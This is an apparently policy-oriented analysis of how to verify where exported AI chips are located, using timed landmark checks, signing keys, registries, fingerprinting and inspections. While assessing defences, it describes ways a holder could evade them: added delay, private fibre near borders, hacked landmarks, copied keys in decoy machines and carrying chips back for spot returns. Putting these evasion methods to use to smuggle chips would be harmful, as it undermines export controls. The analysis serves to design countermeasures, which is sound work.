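If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away at the speed of light in fibre, or 450 at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, the Chinese island nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not there. Any answer within about 19 milliseconds would rule out Hainan at the fibre speed, or within about 13 at the vacuum speed. But southern Malaysia and part of Indonesia are also within 300 kilometres of Singapore, so the 3-millisecond answer does not prove that the chip is in Singapore.

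The limit is much tighter in Gdańsk. Kaliningrad is about 100 kilometres away, so to show that it isn't there, a chip has to answer a Gdańsk landmark in under 1 millisecond if the limit is based on the speed of light in fibre, or under 0.67 milliseconds if it is based on the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip also has to sign its answer within that time.

IAPS gives an example between these two, using real delays between data centres. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way delay is 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka, so IAPS concludes that the chip being in China is implausible. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay rises to 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts the chip within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka. The chip could then be in China, so IAPS recommends an investigation.

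| Chip and landmark | Round trip | Limit in fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Is China excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, landmark in Singapore | 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Yes, on both figures |
| Tokyo, landmark in Osaka | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km | Only on the fibre figure |
| Shanghai, landmark in Osaka | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km | No |

The Tokyo result has little margin, because the nearest part of China, where Jilin province almost reaches the Sea of Japan, is only about 25 kilometres outside the 933-kilometre circle. Part of North Korea is inside the circle, but IAPS dismisses the possibility that the chip is there because a North Korean connection could hardly be so fast. If the calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, the circle reaches Shanghai, about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, and a chip that really is in Tokyo would fail the check. A landmark in Tokyo would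 solve the problem.

### Slow answers from honest devices

Tokyo is about 400 kilometres from Osaka, so a straight fibre would have carried the signal in 2 milliseconds, but the real connection took more than twice as long. Internet traffic follows commercial agreements between network operators, and its route is often indirect. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. Some regional routes are far slower for their length. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

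A verifier can remove part of this slack by sending many challenges and keeping only the fastest answer, since each reply sets a valid upper limit on the device's distance. A later design paper from IAPS suggests about 20 challenges in a row. Repetition doesn't help a dishonest holder, because no number of attempts will produce an answer faster than the cable allows. The paper also recommends comparing readings over hours or days before accusing anyone. The verifier has to choose when the series begins, because a holder who picks the time may move the chip the next day.

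Measuring the two directions separately can also tighten the limit on the device's distance. Suppose a challenge takes 8 milliseconds to arrive and the answer takes 3 to return. Half the round trip is 5.5 milliseconds, so the device could be up to 1,100 kilometres away over fibre, but the shorter leg alone puts it within 600. Abdou designed a protocol that uses the shorter leg and accounts for the possibility that the device cheats.

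The landmark's own connection also affects the timing. The IAPS design paper favours data centres that connect directly to the chip users' internet providers over those on a private backbone, which can add delay. It also warns that providers in places with less developed infrastructure may route domestic traffic through other countries, so a chip there could answer slowly even if it is close to a landmark.

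Firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, so devices in some data centres can't answer a timed check until the operator lets the landmarks' messages through. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how a timed check could work in data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security.

### What a holder gains by adding delay

A holder can easily slow a chip's answers, for example by sending its traffic on a detour. This increases R and therefore D, so it can only make the chip look as though it might be further away. Adding delay can't help a holder in Shenzhen who needs a Singapore landmark to receive an answer in 3 milliseconds.

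Delaying the answer does help against a verifier who, like Gondree and Peterson, accepts a chip because it could be in the right place. IAPS would set a time limit instead, and O'Gara and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators assume the worst when an answer is slow. Delay would then no longer get a chip accepted, but the holder could still blame a bad connection, which IAPS thinks would be very hard to tell from deliberate delay.

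Delay does more damage to methods that treat each delay as an exact distance and look for the point that fits. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 kilometres apart and the chip lies on the straight line between them, 300 kilometres from the first and 700 from the second. The holder slows only the answers to the first landmark, until their delay corresponds to 700 kilometres. The program then picks a point 700 kilometres from both landmarks, which is about 490 kilometres to the side of the line and more than 500 kilometres from the chip. If the program had treated the two distances as upper limits, its region would still have contained the chip's true position.

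IAPS reports that Gill and co-authors used this kind of added delay in a 2010 experiment to move a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. Smaller moves were less likely to be detected. IAPS infers that a holder who wants to avoid detection has to keep the chip within several hundred kilometres of its claimed location. A holder in South Africa with chips registered in Canada would have to delay the answers to each landmark by a different amount, which requires knowing where the landmarks are. Slowing every answer until the chip could be in either country would look highly suspicious.

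Landmarks on all sides of the claimed location make this attack much harder. Suppose the claimed point is inside a triangle formed by three landmarks and the chip is somewhere else. A line that crosses the midpoint of the straight path between the claimed point and the chip at right angles separates the places nearer to the claimed point from those nearer to the chip. Because the claimed point is inside the triangle, at least one landmark must be on its side of that line. The chip would have to answer that landmark as though it were closer than it really is, and added delay can't do that.

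Abdou's method, Client Presence Verification, places three verifying servers around the claimed location. Irregular internet routes weaken the geometric argument, since 50 kilometres changes the delay by only half a millisecond. On ordinary computers, a relay near the claimed location might answer on the client's behalf, so Abdou added a computational puzzle that limits how many clients one relay can serve at a time before the check detects it.

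### Private lines near a border

O'Gara and colleagues worry more about faster answers than slower ones. A holder can get faster answers by renting dark fibre, a private strand of unused optical cable.

Signals on a private fibre can't travel faster than light in glass, so the line can't defeat a check that uses the fibre formula. It can defeat checks that assume the slower speeds of ordinary traffic. The IAPS design paper, for example, proposes that landmarks measure the delays between each other and draw a curve that sets the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of the observations below it. Suppose a verifier calibrates on the Tokyo–Osaka connection, which covers about 86 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip 900 kilometres away answers over a direct private fibre with a one-way delay of 4.5 milliseconds, the verifier calculates that it is within 390 kilometres.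 Calibration makes the circles smaller for every device, but physics no longer guarantees that the device is inside its circle.

A generous time limit creates the same weakness. If a regulator accepts any answer within 2 milliseconds, to avoid failing honest customers in Gdańsk, a chip in Kaliningrad with a private line will pass. Light takes about 1.3 milliseconds to make the round trip through 126 kilometres of fibre, which leaves 0.7 milliseconds for the chip to sign its answer.

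That length comes from IAPS's estimate that the line would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. IAPS assumed $100 to $1,500 per mile, which implies 78 miles, or about 126 kilometres. For the 100 kilometres that IAPS states elsewhere, the same rates give about $6,200 to $93,000. The two city centres are about 123 kilometres apart in a straight line, so the longer distance is more accurate and the 100 kilometres is a rounded figure. A real cable would be somewhat longer and more expensive, and it is unclear whether anyone would lease one across that border.

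Over longer distances, a private line costs more and is less useful to an attacker. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so by IAPS's rates a strand would cost between $160,000 and $2.4 million a month. The round trip would still take 26 milliseconds, which is too slow for the chip to pass as one in Singapore, or even to rule out that it is in Hainan. A private line is a serious threat only where a permitted country and a forbidden one are close together.

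O'Gara and colleagues suggest using many landmarks and repeated measurements, which would make it harder to fake one location consistently. This helps less against a private line. If all the chip's traffic leaves the private line in Gdańsk, every landmark receives answers that look like those of a machine in Gdańsk, except that they arrive about 1.3 milliseconds late. At a landmark in Berlin, that delay could easily look like the effect of a busy network, so extra landmarks help mainly if they are in Gdańsk itself and well connected. IAPS suggests that route-tracing tools and internet providers' records might reveal unusual paths, but it leaves open whether anyone can reliably detect dark fibre.

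A holder needs a link through air or space to beat the fibre formula itself. A radio signal could travel 100 kilometres and back in 0.67 milliseconds, compared with 1 millisecond in fibre. A satellite link would be too slow over that distance, because a signal sent through a satellite orbiting at 550 kilometres travels at least 1,100 kilometres each way, which takes 3.7 milliseconds. IAPS doubts that links through air or space are practical, because converting the signal between cable and radio or laser also takes time.

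Using the vacuum formula removes this last advantage but makes more honest devices fail. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS thought honest devices might fail in more than half of cases. It did not describe the experiments, and the failure rate would depend heavily on how far the landmarks were from the chips.

Suppose that, in the same invented stock of 1,000 chips, 50 of which have been diverted to a forbidden country, half of the other 950 answer too slowly to prove where they are. The check then clears 475 chips, none of them diverted, and leaves 525 under suspicion, including all 50 diverted ones. A suspect chip therefore has a 9.5 per cent chance of being diverted, compared with 5 per cent for a chip picked at random. By contrast, passing an address check proves little, but failing one is informative. If better landmarks cut the timing check's failure rate among honest chips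 to 5 per cent, about half of the suspects would be diverted chips, and the list would be worth giving to an inspector.

### Landmarks that report false times

An adversary can also attack the landmarks. If a hacked landmark in Singapore reports that a chip in Shanghai answered in 3 milliseconds, the formula will place the chip near Singapore. IAPS cites Jiang and co-authors (2021), who found that manipulating a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated position by about 700 kilometres. According to IAPS, manipulating landmarks may give an attacker more reliable control than delaying messages, because congestion and route changes no longer interfere.

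If a regulator believes that an adversary might control up to m landmarks, it should accept "not in China" only when m + 1 landmarks each exclude China on their own. At least one of them must then be honest, and one honest measurement is enough. With m = 2, every chip needs three landmarks close enough to prove the claim, so this protection requires more servers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Peiyao Sheng and co-authors, instead uses a statistical method designed to keep its estimates accurate when some landmarks report false distances.

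Landmarks within an adversary's reach are the most exposed. IAPS worries that China's military could get physical access to servers in China. However, the verifier doesn't need landmarks there to confirm that a chip is outside China. A slow answer to a server in Shanghai doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the holder may have added the delay. Only fast answers to landmarks in permitted places count as evidence.

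The verifier also has to know where each landmark is. If a server's owner lists it in Gdańsk but it is actually in Kaliningrad, every chip near it will appear to be in Poland. A listing can be wrong by accident. In the tests described below, one volunteer's measuring device reported a physically impossible time because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers discarded it as inconsistent with the others.

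O'Gara and colleagues add that attackers could flood landmarks with traffic until they stop working, or tamper with the landmarks' clocks. According to the IAPS design paper, most floods will probably last only hours, so the verifier can measure again later. A tampered clock is worse because it produces plausible readings. One way to find it is to check the landmarks against each other regularly.

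### Tests on real machines

Alpay and Alpay (2026) ran the most detailed recent test on AI chips, described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented processors from cloud companies and checked from the outside whether the machines were where the companies said. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, they first timed messages to 30 public landmarks. The tightest limit on its location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which excluded nine of the ten false locations they list, including New York and Mumbai, but included Reykjavik as well as Sofia.

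Timing messages to the machine from many places at once, using a public network of small measuring devices called RIPE Atlas, gave much better results. For an Nvidia B200, 168 usable devices placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. The nearest device recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 kilometres from that device. An older V100 could be placed only within 270 kilometres of its claimed site, even though 167 devices took part, because the nearest honest device was further away. Having one measuring device close by therefore matters more than the total number.

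The test rejected all the false locations for both processors, but these locations appear to have been cities spread around the world. Rejecting Tokyo or Sydney is little evidence that a check can distinguish Gdańsk from Kaliningrad. The providers also had no reason to interfere with the timing, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host could add delay or stop responding.

| Test | Landmarks | Accuracy |
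|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz, Europe, 2022 (cited by IAPS) | 80, from a network of 3,500 | Median error under 100 km |
| *BFT-PoLoc*, United States | 450 | Within 100 km for a large part of the area |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, Sofia | 30 | Circle of 3,168 km |

With a median error under 100 kilometres, half of the estimates could still be off by much more than that. The median is a good measure for locating honest machines, but a regulator who wants to prove that a particular chip is outside a country needs an upper limit on the error for that chip. These results also don't cover Southeast Asia, which much of the suspected smuggling passes through. IAPS's design paper acknowledges that accuracy in permitted countries still needs testing.

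Someone has also tried the method on Nvidia's H100, the AI chip most often mentioned in smuggling cases. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary but successful. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that it used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. Neither account names the builder or gives the measured times and distances. The prototype is therefore evidence that an H100 can take part in a signed exchange with rented servers, but the accounts don't show how precisely the exchange locates the chip. Nvidia has since developed its own tool that uses the same principle.

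Estimates differ on how long a full system would take. Avellar and Grunewald list it among the measures possible in about a year, and Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method highly feasible but estimates two to four years.

### What a landmark network costs

Published cost estimates also disagree, by more than a factor of ten. In 2024 IAPS wrote that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald estimated under $1 million for developing the chip's firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They credit both figures to the 2024 paper, but it gives no such annual cost, and its $1 million covers the whole system.

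Transformer explains that the larger figure comes from an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The 2024 paper assumed several dozen servers at most. It estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these numbers extremely tentative. The table compares the two estimates over three years, taking "several dozen" to mean 36.

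| Estimate | Servers | Cost of each server | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | 36 | $1,500–3,000, then $2,000–6,500 a year | $270,000–810,000 |
| Transformer, citing IAPS | 100–500 | About $25,000 a year | $7.5–37.5 million |

The $1 million figure is right for a small network over a short period. At the same prices, 50 servers would cost between $575,000 and almost $1.8 million over five years. The rest of the gap comes from the yearly price, and Transformer does not say what the $25,000 includes. A hardened server in a locked rack, with staff to watch it, could plausibly cost several times as much as a standard one.

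The number of servers needed depends on the location claim being checked. IAPS thinks several landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because they are far from restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, it expects to need one for each major city or subregion. Proving that a chip is in Singapore, or requiring three independent landmarks for every chip, raises the number towards the hundreds. Rented cloud servers, which the H100 prototype used, could reduce the cost if their connections are direct enough and the verifier can confirm where they are.

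Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the value of the hardware. Spread over 100,000 chips, it comes to $125 per chip per year, or about 0.33% of the $37,500 that smugglers' customers have paid for one.

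## Keeping the device's identity from being copied or moved

A landmark's timing limits how far away the signer of the answer can be. Suppose a holder in Singapore copies the signing key out of a chip, loads it into an ordinary computer in the same rack and ships the chip to Shenzhen. The computer can then answer every challenge within 3 milliseconds with a valid signature. The landmark's timing is correct, but it limits the distance to the computer that now holds the key, not to the chip. Tee and Happel call such a stand-in a decoy. This risk is why nearly all the timed methods that IAPS surveyed have a separate part for proving that the real device replied.

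### From a random number to a known chip

The proof of identity depends on a pair of keys. The chip holds the private key, which makes signatures, and never gives it out. Anyone may have the public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. At the factory the maker issues a certificate, a small file that contains the chip's public key and carries the maker's own signature. Nvidia puts one in each of its data-centre processors, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese report that draws on The Register. A check then takes five steps:

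1. The landmark picks a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number, together with a digest of its firmware, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark notes when the answer arrives, which gives the limit on distance.
4. The verifier checks the chip's signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's public key.
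5. The verifier looks up the chip in a registry to learn who owns it and where it should be.

The number has to be new each time, or a holder could record the chip's answers before shipping the chip and replay them from a decoy. It also has to come from a range too large to record in full. If there were only 65,536 possible numbers and the chip signed one every 2 milliseconds, a holder could collect every answer in just over two minutes. With a 128-bit number, that would take far longer than the age of the universe.

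The digest is a short number computed from the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. Any change to the firmware changes the digest, so the verifier can tell whether the chip runs an approved version without seeing the customer's models or data. Code fixed in the silicon has to compute the digest before the firmware starts, because altered firmware could otherwise report the digest of the genuine version.

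### What each safeguard prevents

| Condition | What a holder could do if it failed |
|---|---|
| The private key cannot leave the chip | Copy the key to a decoy at the registered site and move the chip |
| Each chip has its own key | Extract one key, or leave one chip behind, and answer for the whole stock |
| Nobody can alter the firmware | Make the chip sign false statements about itself, and perhaps reveal its key |
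| Nobody can restore old firmware | Return to a version with a known flaw and exploit it |
| A registry ties each key to a serial number, owner and site | Remove a chip without anyone noticing that an answer is missing |

The key must also sit on the same piece of silicon as the processors that do the computing. If it sat in a separate part on the circuit board, a holder could leave that part in Singapore and ship the rest.

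If each chip has its own key, an attacker must pay to extract the key from every chip. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory spends $500,000 learning to extract keys and then $20,000 on each chip. Extracting the keys from 1,000 chips would cost $20.5 million, or $20,500 per chip, which is more than half of the $37,500 that smugglers' customers have paid for a chip. If all the chips shared a key, the laboratory would need to open only one, and the cost would fall to $520 per chip.

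The holder also needs each chip to work after its key is extracted, since he wants to compute with it or sell it. If extraction ruins one chip in three, he loses a third of his stock. If the chips all shared one key, he could extract it by sacrificing a single chip.

A firmware flaw that exposed the keys would remove this protection, because an attacker could extract each chip's key by running a program. The maker could then revoke the certificates of the affected chips, but honest owners of the same model could no longer prove where their chips were. The maker could issue new keys only if the design allowed it, and someone would have to confirm that each chip was genuine before it received one.

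CNAS proposes to enforce the firmware conditions with a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, its operating licence was current. Owners would then have to install a fix. The licence does not defeat a decoy, because a holder with a copied key could collect the licence in Singapore and pass it on to the chip in Shenzhen.

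CNAS points out that much of this technology is already in use. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games rely on a security component in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Google's system shows that attestation works on a large scale, but Google holds those chips itself and does not want to deceive its own check. Games are a closer parallel to chip smuggling because the person who might cheat owns the computer, though a cheating player gains far less than a smuggler.

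Older chips may also support attestation less well. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia's location feature relied on confidential computing, hardware functions that protect data and code during processing. Nvidia expected to introduce the feature on its Blackwell chips, which have expanded attestation, and was still looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere chips. A specification should therefore say which chip generations it covers and what it requires of the others.

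### The registry behind the key

A valid signature identifies a key, but the verifier must also know which key to expect at which location. IAPS suggests that a chip registry might contain a unique identifier (such as the serial number), the company that bought the chip, and the site or country where it operates. For a timed check, the registry also needs the chip's public key.

Without a registry, the verifier would not notice missing answers. Suppose a customer holds 1,000 chips, has sent 60 of them to a forbidden country, and keeps those 60 offline. The verifier receives 940 valid answers from the right place and sees nothing wrong. With a registry, it also has the serial numbers of the 60 chips that have not answered, and can ask the customer to produce them.

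IAPS describes a similar system that mobile phone networks already run. Each handset sends its identification number when it joins a network, and the network refuses it if the number is on a list of stolen phones. But the number is not a signature, so the network cannot distinguish between two handsets that send the same one. A chip registry built on serial numbers alone would have the same weakness.

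The maker can record a chip's key and serial number in the registry at the factory, before anyone has a reason to lie. The owner and site are less reliable entries because they are reported later, by people who may have a reason to lie. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Each sale also makes the registry out of date unless the seller reports it. A rule could leave the last registered owner responsible for the chip until the next one accepts it, which would give sellers a reason to report promptly.

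A registry created now would start with large gaps. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The maker may still have the public keys of those chips, but it does not know who has the chips. Smuggled chips that do not respond would be hard to distinguish from chips that honest owners have retired, lost or never enrolled.

IAPS thinks a registry combined with location checks would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state actors. That depends on the keys staying secret, because a holder who copied them could give every chip a decoy that matches the registry perfectly. CSET's researchers rated inventory management tools as too insecure to verify location on their own.

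### Tamper evidence and tamper-proofing

Nvidia does not promise that its keys are safe from someone who has the chip. According to a 2025 Nvidia white paper cited by Tee and Happel, the company's confidential-computing functions are not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. Tee and Happel name laboratory instruments that such an attacker might use but do not estimate a price, so the $20,000 assumed above could be much too high or too low.

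Tamper-evident hardware would keep a trace of such an attack, but the trace helps only if someone inspects the chip. This is a problem for location checks because the chip may have been moved. If a chip registered in Singapore is now in Shenzhen, an inspector visiting the Singapore site would not see the broken seal, only an empty slot or a replica with the right label.

Seals that are hard to copy let an inspector tell a genuine chip from a replica. Seals can also expose a holder who extracts keys while the chips are still at the registered site, because the broken seals remain there until he ships the chips. But if he ships them a week after breaking the seals, a single surprise inspection each year has only about a 2 per cent chance of falling in that week. After the shipment, any inspection could reveal that the chips are missing, provided the inspector asks to see particular serial numbers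 instead of examining whatever is on the rack.

To make extraction fail outright, CNAS suggests work on tamper-proof enclosures, which nobody could open to modify the chip without compromising its operation. A smuggler who broke into one would destroy the chip, so the protection would not depend on an inspector detecting the break-in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on gathering evidence of how AI clusters are used, also lists tamper-proof enclosures among the proposed solutions and credits the idea to Happel, who works at TamperSec.

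Enclosures would also burden honest customers. Technicians open servers to replace faulty parts, and an enclosure that disables a chip when it detects intrusion may sometimes be triggered by vibration or a careless repair. If enclosures wrongly disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, a stock of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth $3.75 million at $37,500 each. The maker would have to replace them or reactivate them in a way that smugglers couldn't use.

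CNAS proposes a firmware update that would add an early form of operating licence to exported chips before either kind of protection is ready. Its report also recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of today's AI chips, which would help to replace guesses about the cost of extraction with evidence.

In January 2024, it estimated that leading firms would need to work for 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security. If they had started then, that period would end between July 2025 and January 2028. In May 2026, Tee and Happel still treated physical extraction as an open weakness.

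Avellar and Grunewald's one-year estimate for timed checks is consistent with this, because those checks use the keys already in the chips. A regulator could have such a check running years before the keys can withstand an attack by a well-equipped device holder.

### Recognising a chip by its manufacturing flaws

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Software can measure some of these differences, even between chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used variations in speed among a graphics processor's computing units to tell apart otherwise identical machines through a web browser. It treated this as a privacy threat to internet users, but a verifier could use the same differences to identify a smuggled chip.

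The method builds on 2025 work by Hohentanner and co-authors. The chip's parallel processors race to read a shared counter and add one to it, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Tee and Happel added a seed, a number from the verifier that determines which threads race and how long each waits before starting. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so a recorded answer to one seed can't be reused for another. Before the chip is sold, the maker runs the race with many seeds and stores the results. Later the verifier sends an unused seed and compares the answer with the stored one.

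They tested the function on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. Eight of the ten runs served as the stored record and the other two as later checks. The closest stored record belonged to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. This rose to 100 per cent when the verifier used the better of two runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

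Even 98.8 per cent accuracy would mean about 12 failures in each round of checks on 1,000 honest chips, though the verifier could repeat the check. Scale is a bigger problem, because the test involved picking the best match from 24 chips, while a smuggler with thousands could search for the one that most resembles the chip he wants to replace. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of chips to require more fingerprints from each. They also list temperature, transport and power cycles as possible sources of drift, and every exported chip goes through all three between the factory and its first check.

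The timing is harder to fix. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the function has to run inside the timed exchange. Otherwise a decoy could reply at once and fetch the fingerprint from the real chip afterwards. A holder who made the function run 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometres of fibre, more than the distance from Shenzhen to Singapore. A gain of 7 per cent would let him put the chip anywhere on Earth. Tee and Happel recognise that an adversary might optimise the function or overclock the chip. To tell Gdańsk from Kaliningrad, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible run time to within about 0.03 per cent.

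Unlike a list of public keys, a registry of expected fingerprints must also be kept secret, because anyone who stole it could program a decoy with all the answers. At eight runs per seed, recording enough fingerprints for five years of weekly checks would occupy each chip for about 100 minutes before sale, or almost 12 hours for daily checks.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting functions, so that an adversary who has beaten all the known ones could still be caught by a new one. But the maker has to run each function on a chip while the chip is in trusted hands, so a new function couldn't be used on chips already sold unless their owners returned them.

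Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* describes an unrelated kind of fingerprint. An independent research group, UnemploymentLabs, compared statistical patterns in published AI models with the number of computing units in each Nvidia chip family, and concluded that developers had trained several Chinese models on Blackwell chips. The method can indicate a chip family, but it cannot identify a single chip or show where the chips were. A match does not prove smuggling, because Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips abroad.

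Manufacturing fingerprints may be more useful for on-site inspections than for checks from a distant landmark. An inspector beside a server can disconnect it from the network and run the function with an unused seed. The 2.9-second wait no longer matters, because a disconnected server cannot get the answer from another country. A replica with a copied key would pass an attestation check under the same conditions, but to pass the fingerprint check it would also have to imitate the manufacturing flaws of the chip it replaced.

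## Choosing a set of checks for each level of adversary

No single check stops every holder, because a relay defeats an address check and a copied key defeats a timed one. A specification therefore has to combine several checks, chosen according to who holds the hardware and how much of it they hold.

IAPS thinks that simple methods such as GPS will probably be enough for minimally adversarial holders, and that timed checks will probably deter covert ones. It doesn't claim that checks are certain to work against open adversaries, though these would pay more to run an illicit cluster and would occasionally get caught. It compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled senders get past it.

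The attack costs support the first judgement, but the method contributes little to compliance. Anyone can buy the equipment to fake GPS for $223, so a supervised company complies mainly because of what it would lose if it were caught. The judgement about covert adversaries holds only if the chip's key is safe and the nearest forbidden country is far away. Near Kaliningrad, a holder with 10,000 chips could easily afford a private line. A covert holder can also stop answering the checks. The comparison with a spam filter understates the harm of a miss, because a missed smuggler may have thousands of chips, while a missed email wastes a few seconds.

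### Inspections, video and random returns

An inspector can examine a chip that does not respond. Avellar and Grunewald describe several such checks and rate them alongside timing checks.

| Check | In use for verification? | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Similar checks are | Low | Forged papers, obscure company structures |
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | Staged equipment, high cost |
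| Fixed video cameras | Similar checks are | Medium | Synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Similar checks are | Medium | Staging, synthetic video |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | No | High | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |
| Timed answers | No | High | Chips in transit or storage cannot answer |

Avellar and Grunewald rate a check "high" if it is difficult to evade for all the adversaries they considered, who were well-resourced firms with state links, companies buying through shells, and brokers. They rate it "medium" if a sophisticated actor can get around it. Most of these adversaries fit the covert level, so a high rating gives little assurance against a state that doesn't mind being discovered. They say that the ratings are their own judgement and that they tested nothing. Their rating for timed answers looks generous, since they list detours, private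 fibre and hacked landmarks as ways to evade the method.

An on-site inspection needs preparation to be worth its cost. Avellar and Grunewald want the company to submit its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of its representatives beforehand. Inspectors should then check those people's credentials, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works, since the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly did not. Counting machines is a much weaker check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its processors when he defended its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation over suspected diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A specification should require each sampled chip to sign a fresh challenge while the inspector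 watches.

Video costs less than a visit, but a company could replace the live picture with a software-generated one. The auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras should also sign their footage and have each other in view, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another.

All inspections examine the places that the holder declares. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections of declared facilities missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. An inspector at a declared site can discover that chips are missing, but will not find out where they went.

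Requiring randomly chosen chips to be brought to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours removes the need for a site visit. Avellar and Grunewald would start with places where chips are at high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

A chip that arrives within the 48-hour deadline may still have been abroad when the verifier requested it. According to the Republic of Agora (2024), a website that republishes policy analysis, 609 H100s fit in one small freight box. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could carry the requested chip back and post it locally with a genuine courier receipt. The verifier can make this much harder by also requiring the chip to answer a timed challenge within an hour of the request. That works only for chips that are running, so a smuggler would still have the full two days to return a chip stored in a warehouse.

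### How many chips to check

The earlier sampling formula, solved for the number of requests k, shows how many a regulator needs for a chosen probability p of hitting a missing chip when a share f is missing:

k = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip takes 29 checks if 10 per cent of the fleet's chips are missing and 299 if 1 per cent are. The formula assumes a fleet so large that checking some chips doesn't change the share missing among the rest. A small fleet needs slightly fewer checks, such as 25 if ten of its 100 chips are missing.

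The calculations assume a cloud company with a lawful fleet of 10,000 H100s at $23,000 each, which is a realistic size. The price is based on a report in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that three smuggling cases in 2024 moved nearly 10,000 H100s, worth about $230 million, to China. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) puts the variable cost of a returned chip, mostly shipping and staff time, at $200.

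| Share missing | Checks in a very large fleet | Checks in a fleet of 10,000 | Cost in the fleet of 10,000 | Value of the missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 | $5,800 | $23 million |
| 1% | 299 | 294 | $58,800 | $2.3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,588 | $517,600 | $230,000 |

In the last row, the regulator would spend more than twice what the ten missing chips are worth, so recovering their value would not justify the search, though there may be other reasons to search for them. The $200 leaves out about $10.8 million a year that CNAS budgeted for staff in 30 offices, equipment and spare chips to lend to owners. Spread over 5,000 returns a year, these fixed costs would add about $2,160 to each return.

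CNAS designed its programme to detect smuggling on a national scale. Inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year would give 90 per cent confidence of noticing, within any six months, that 10,000 chips had vanished from a stock of a million. At the same rate, a single fleet of 10,000 chips would get five checks a year. Those checks would have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip if a tenth of the fleet were gone, and about a 5 per cent chance if 1 per cent were gone. A regulator who needs to vouch for one company has to set a separate sampling rate for it.

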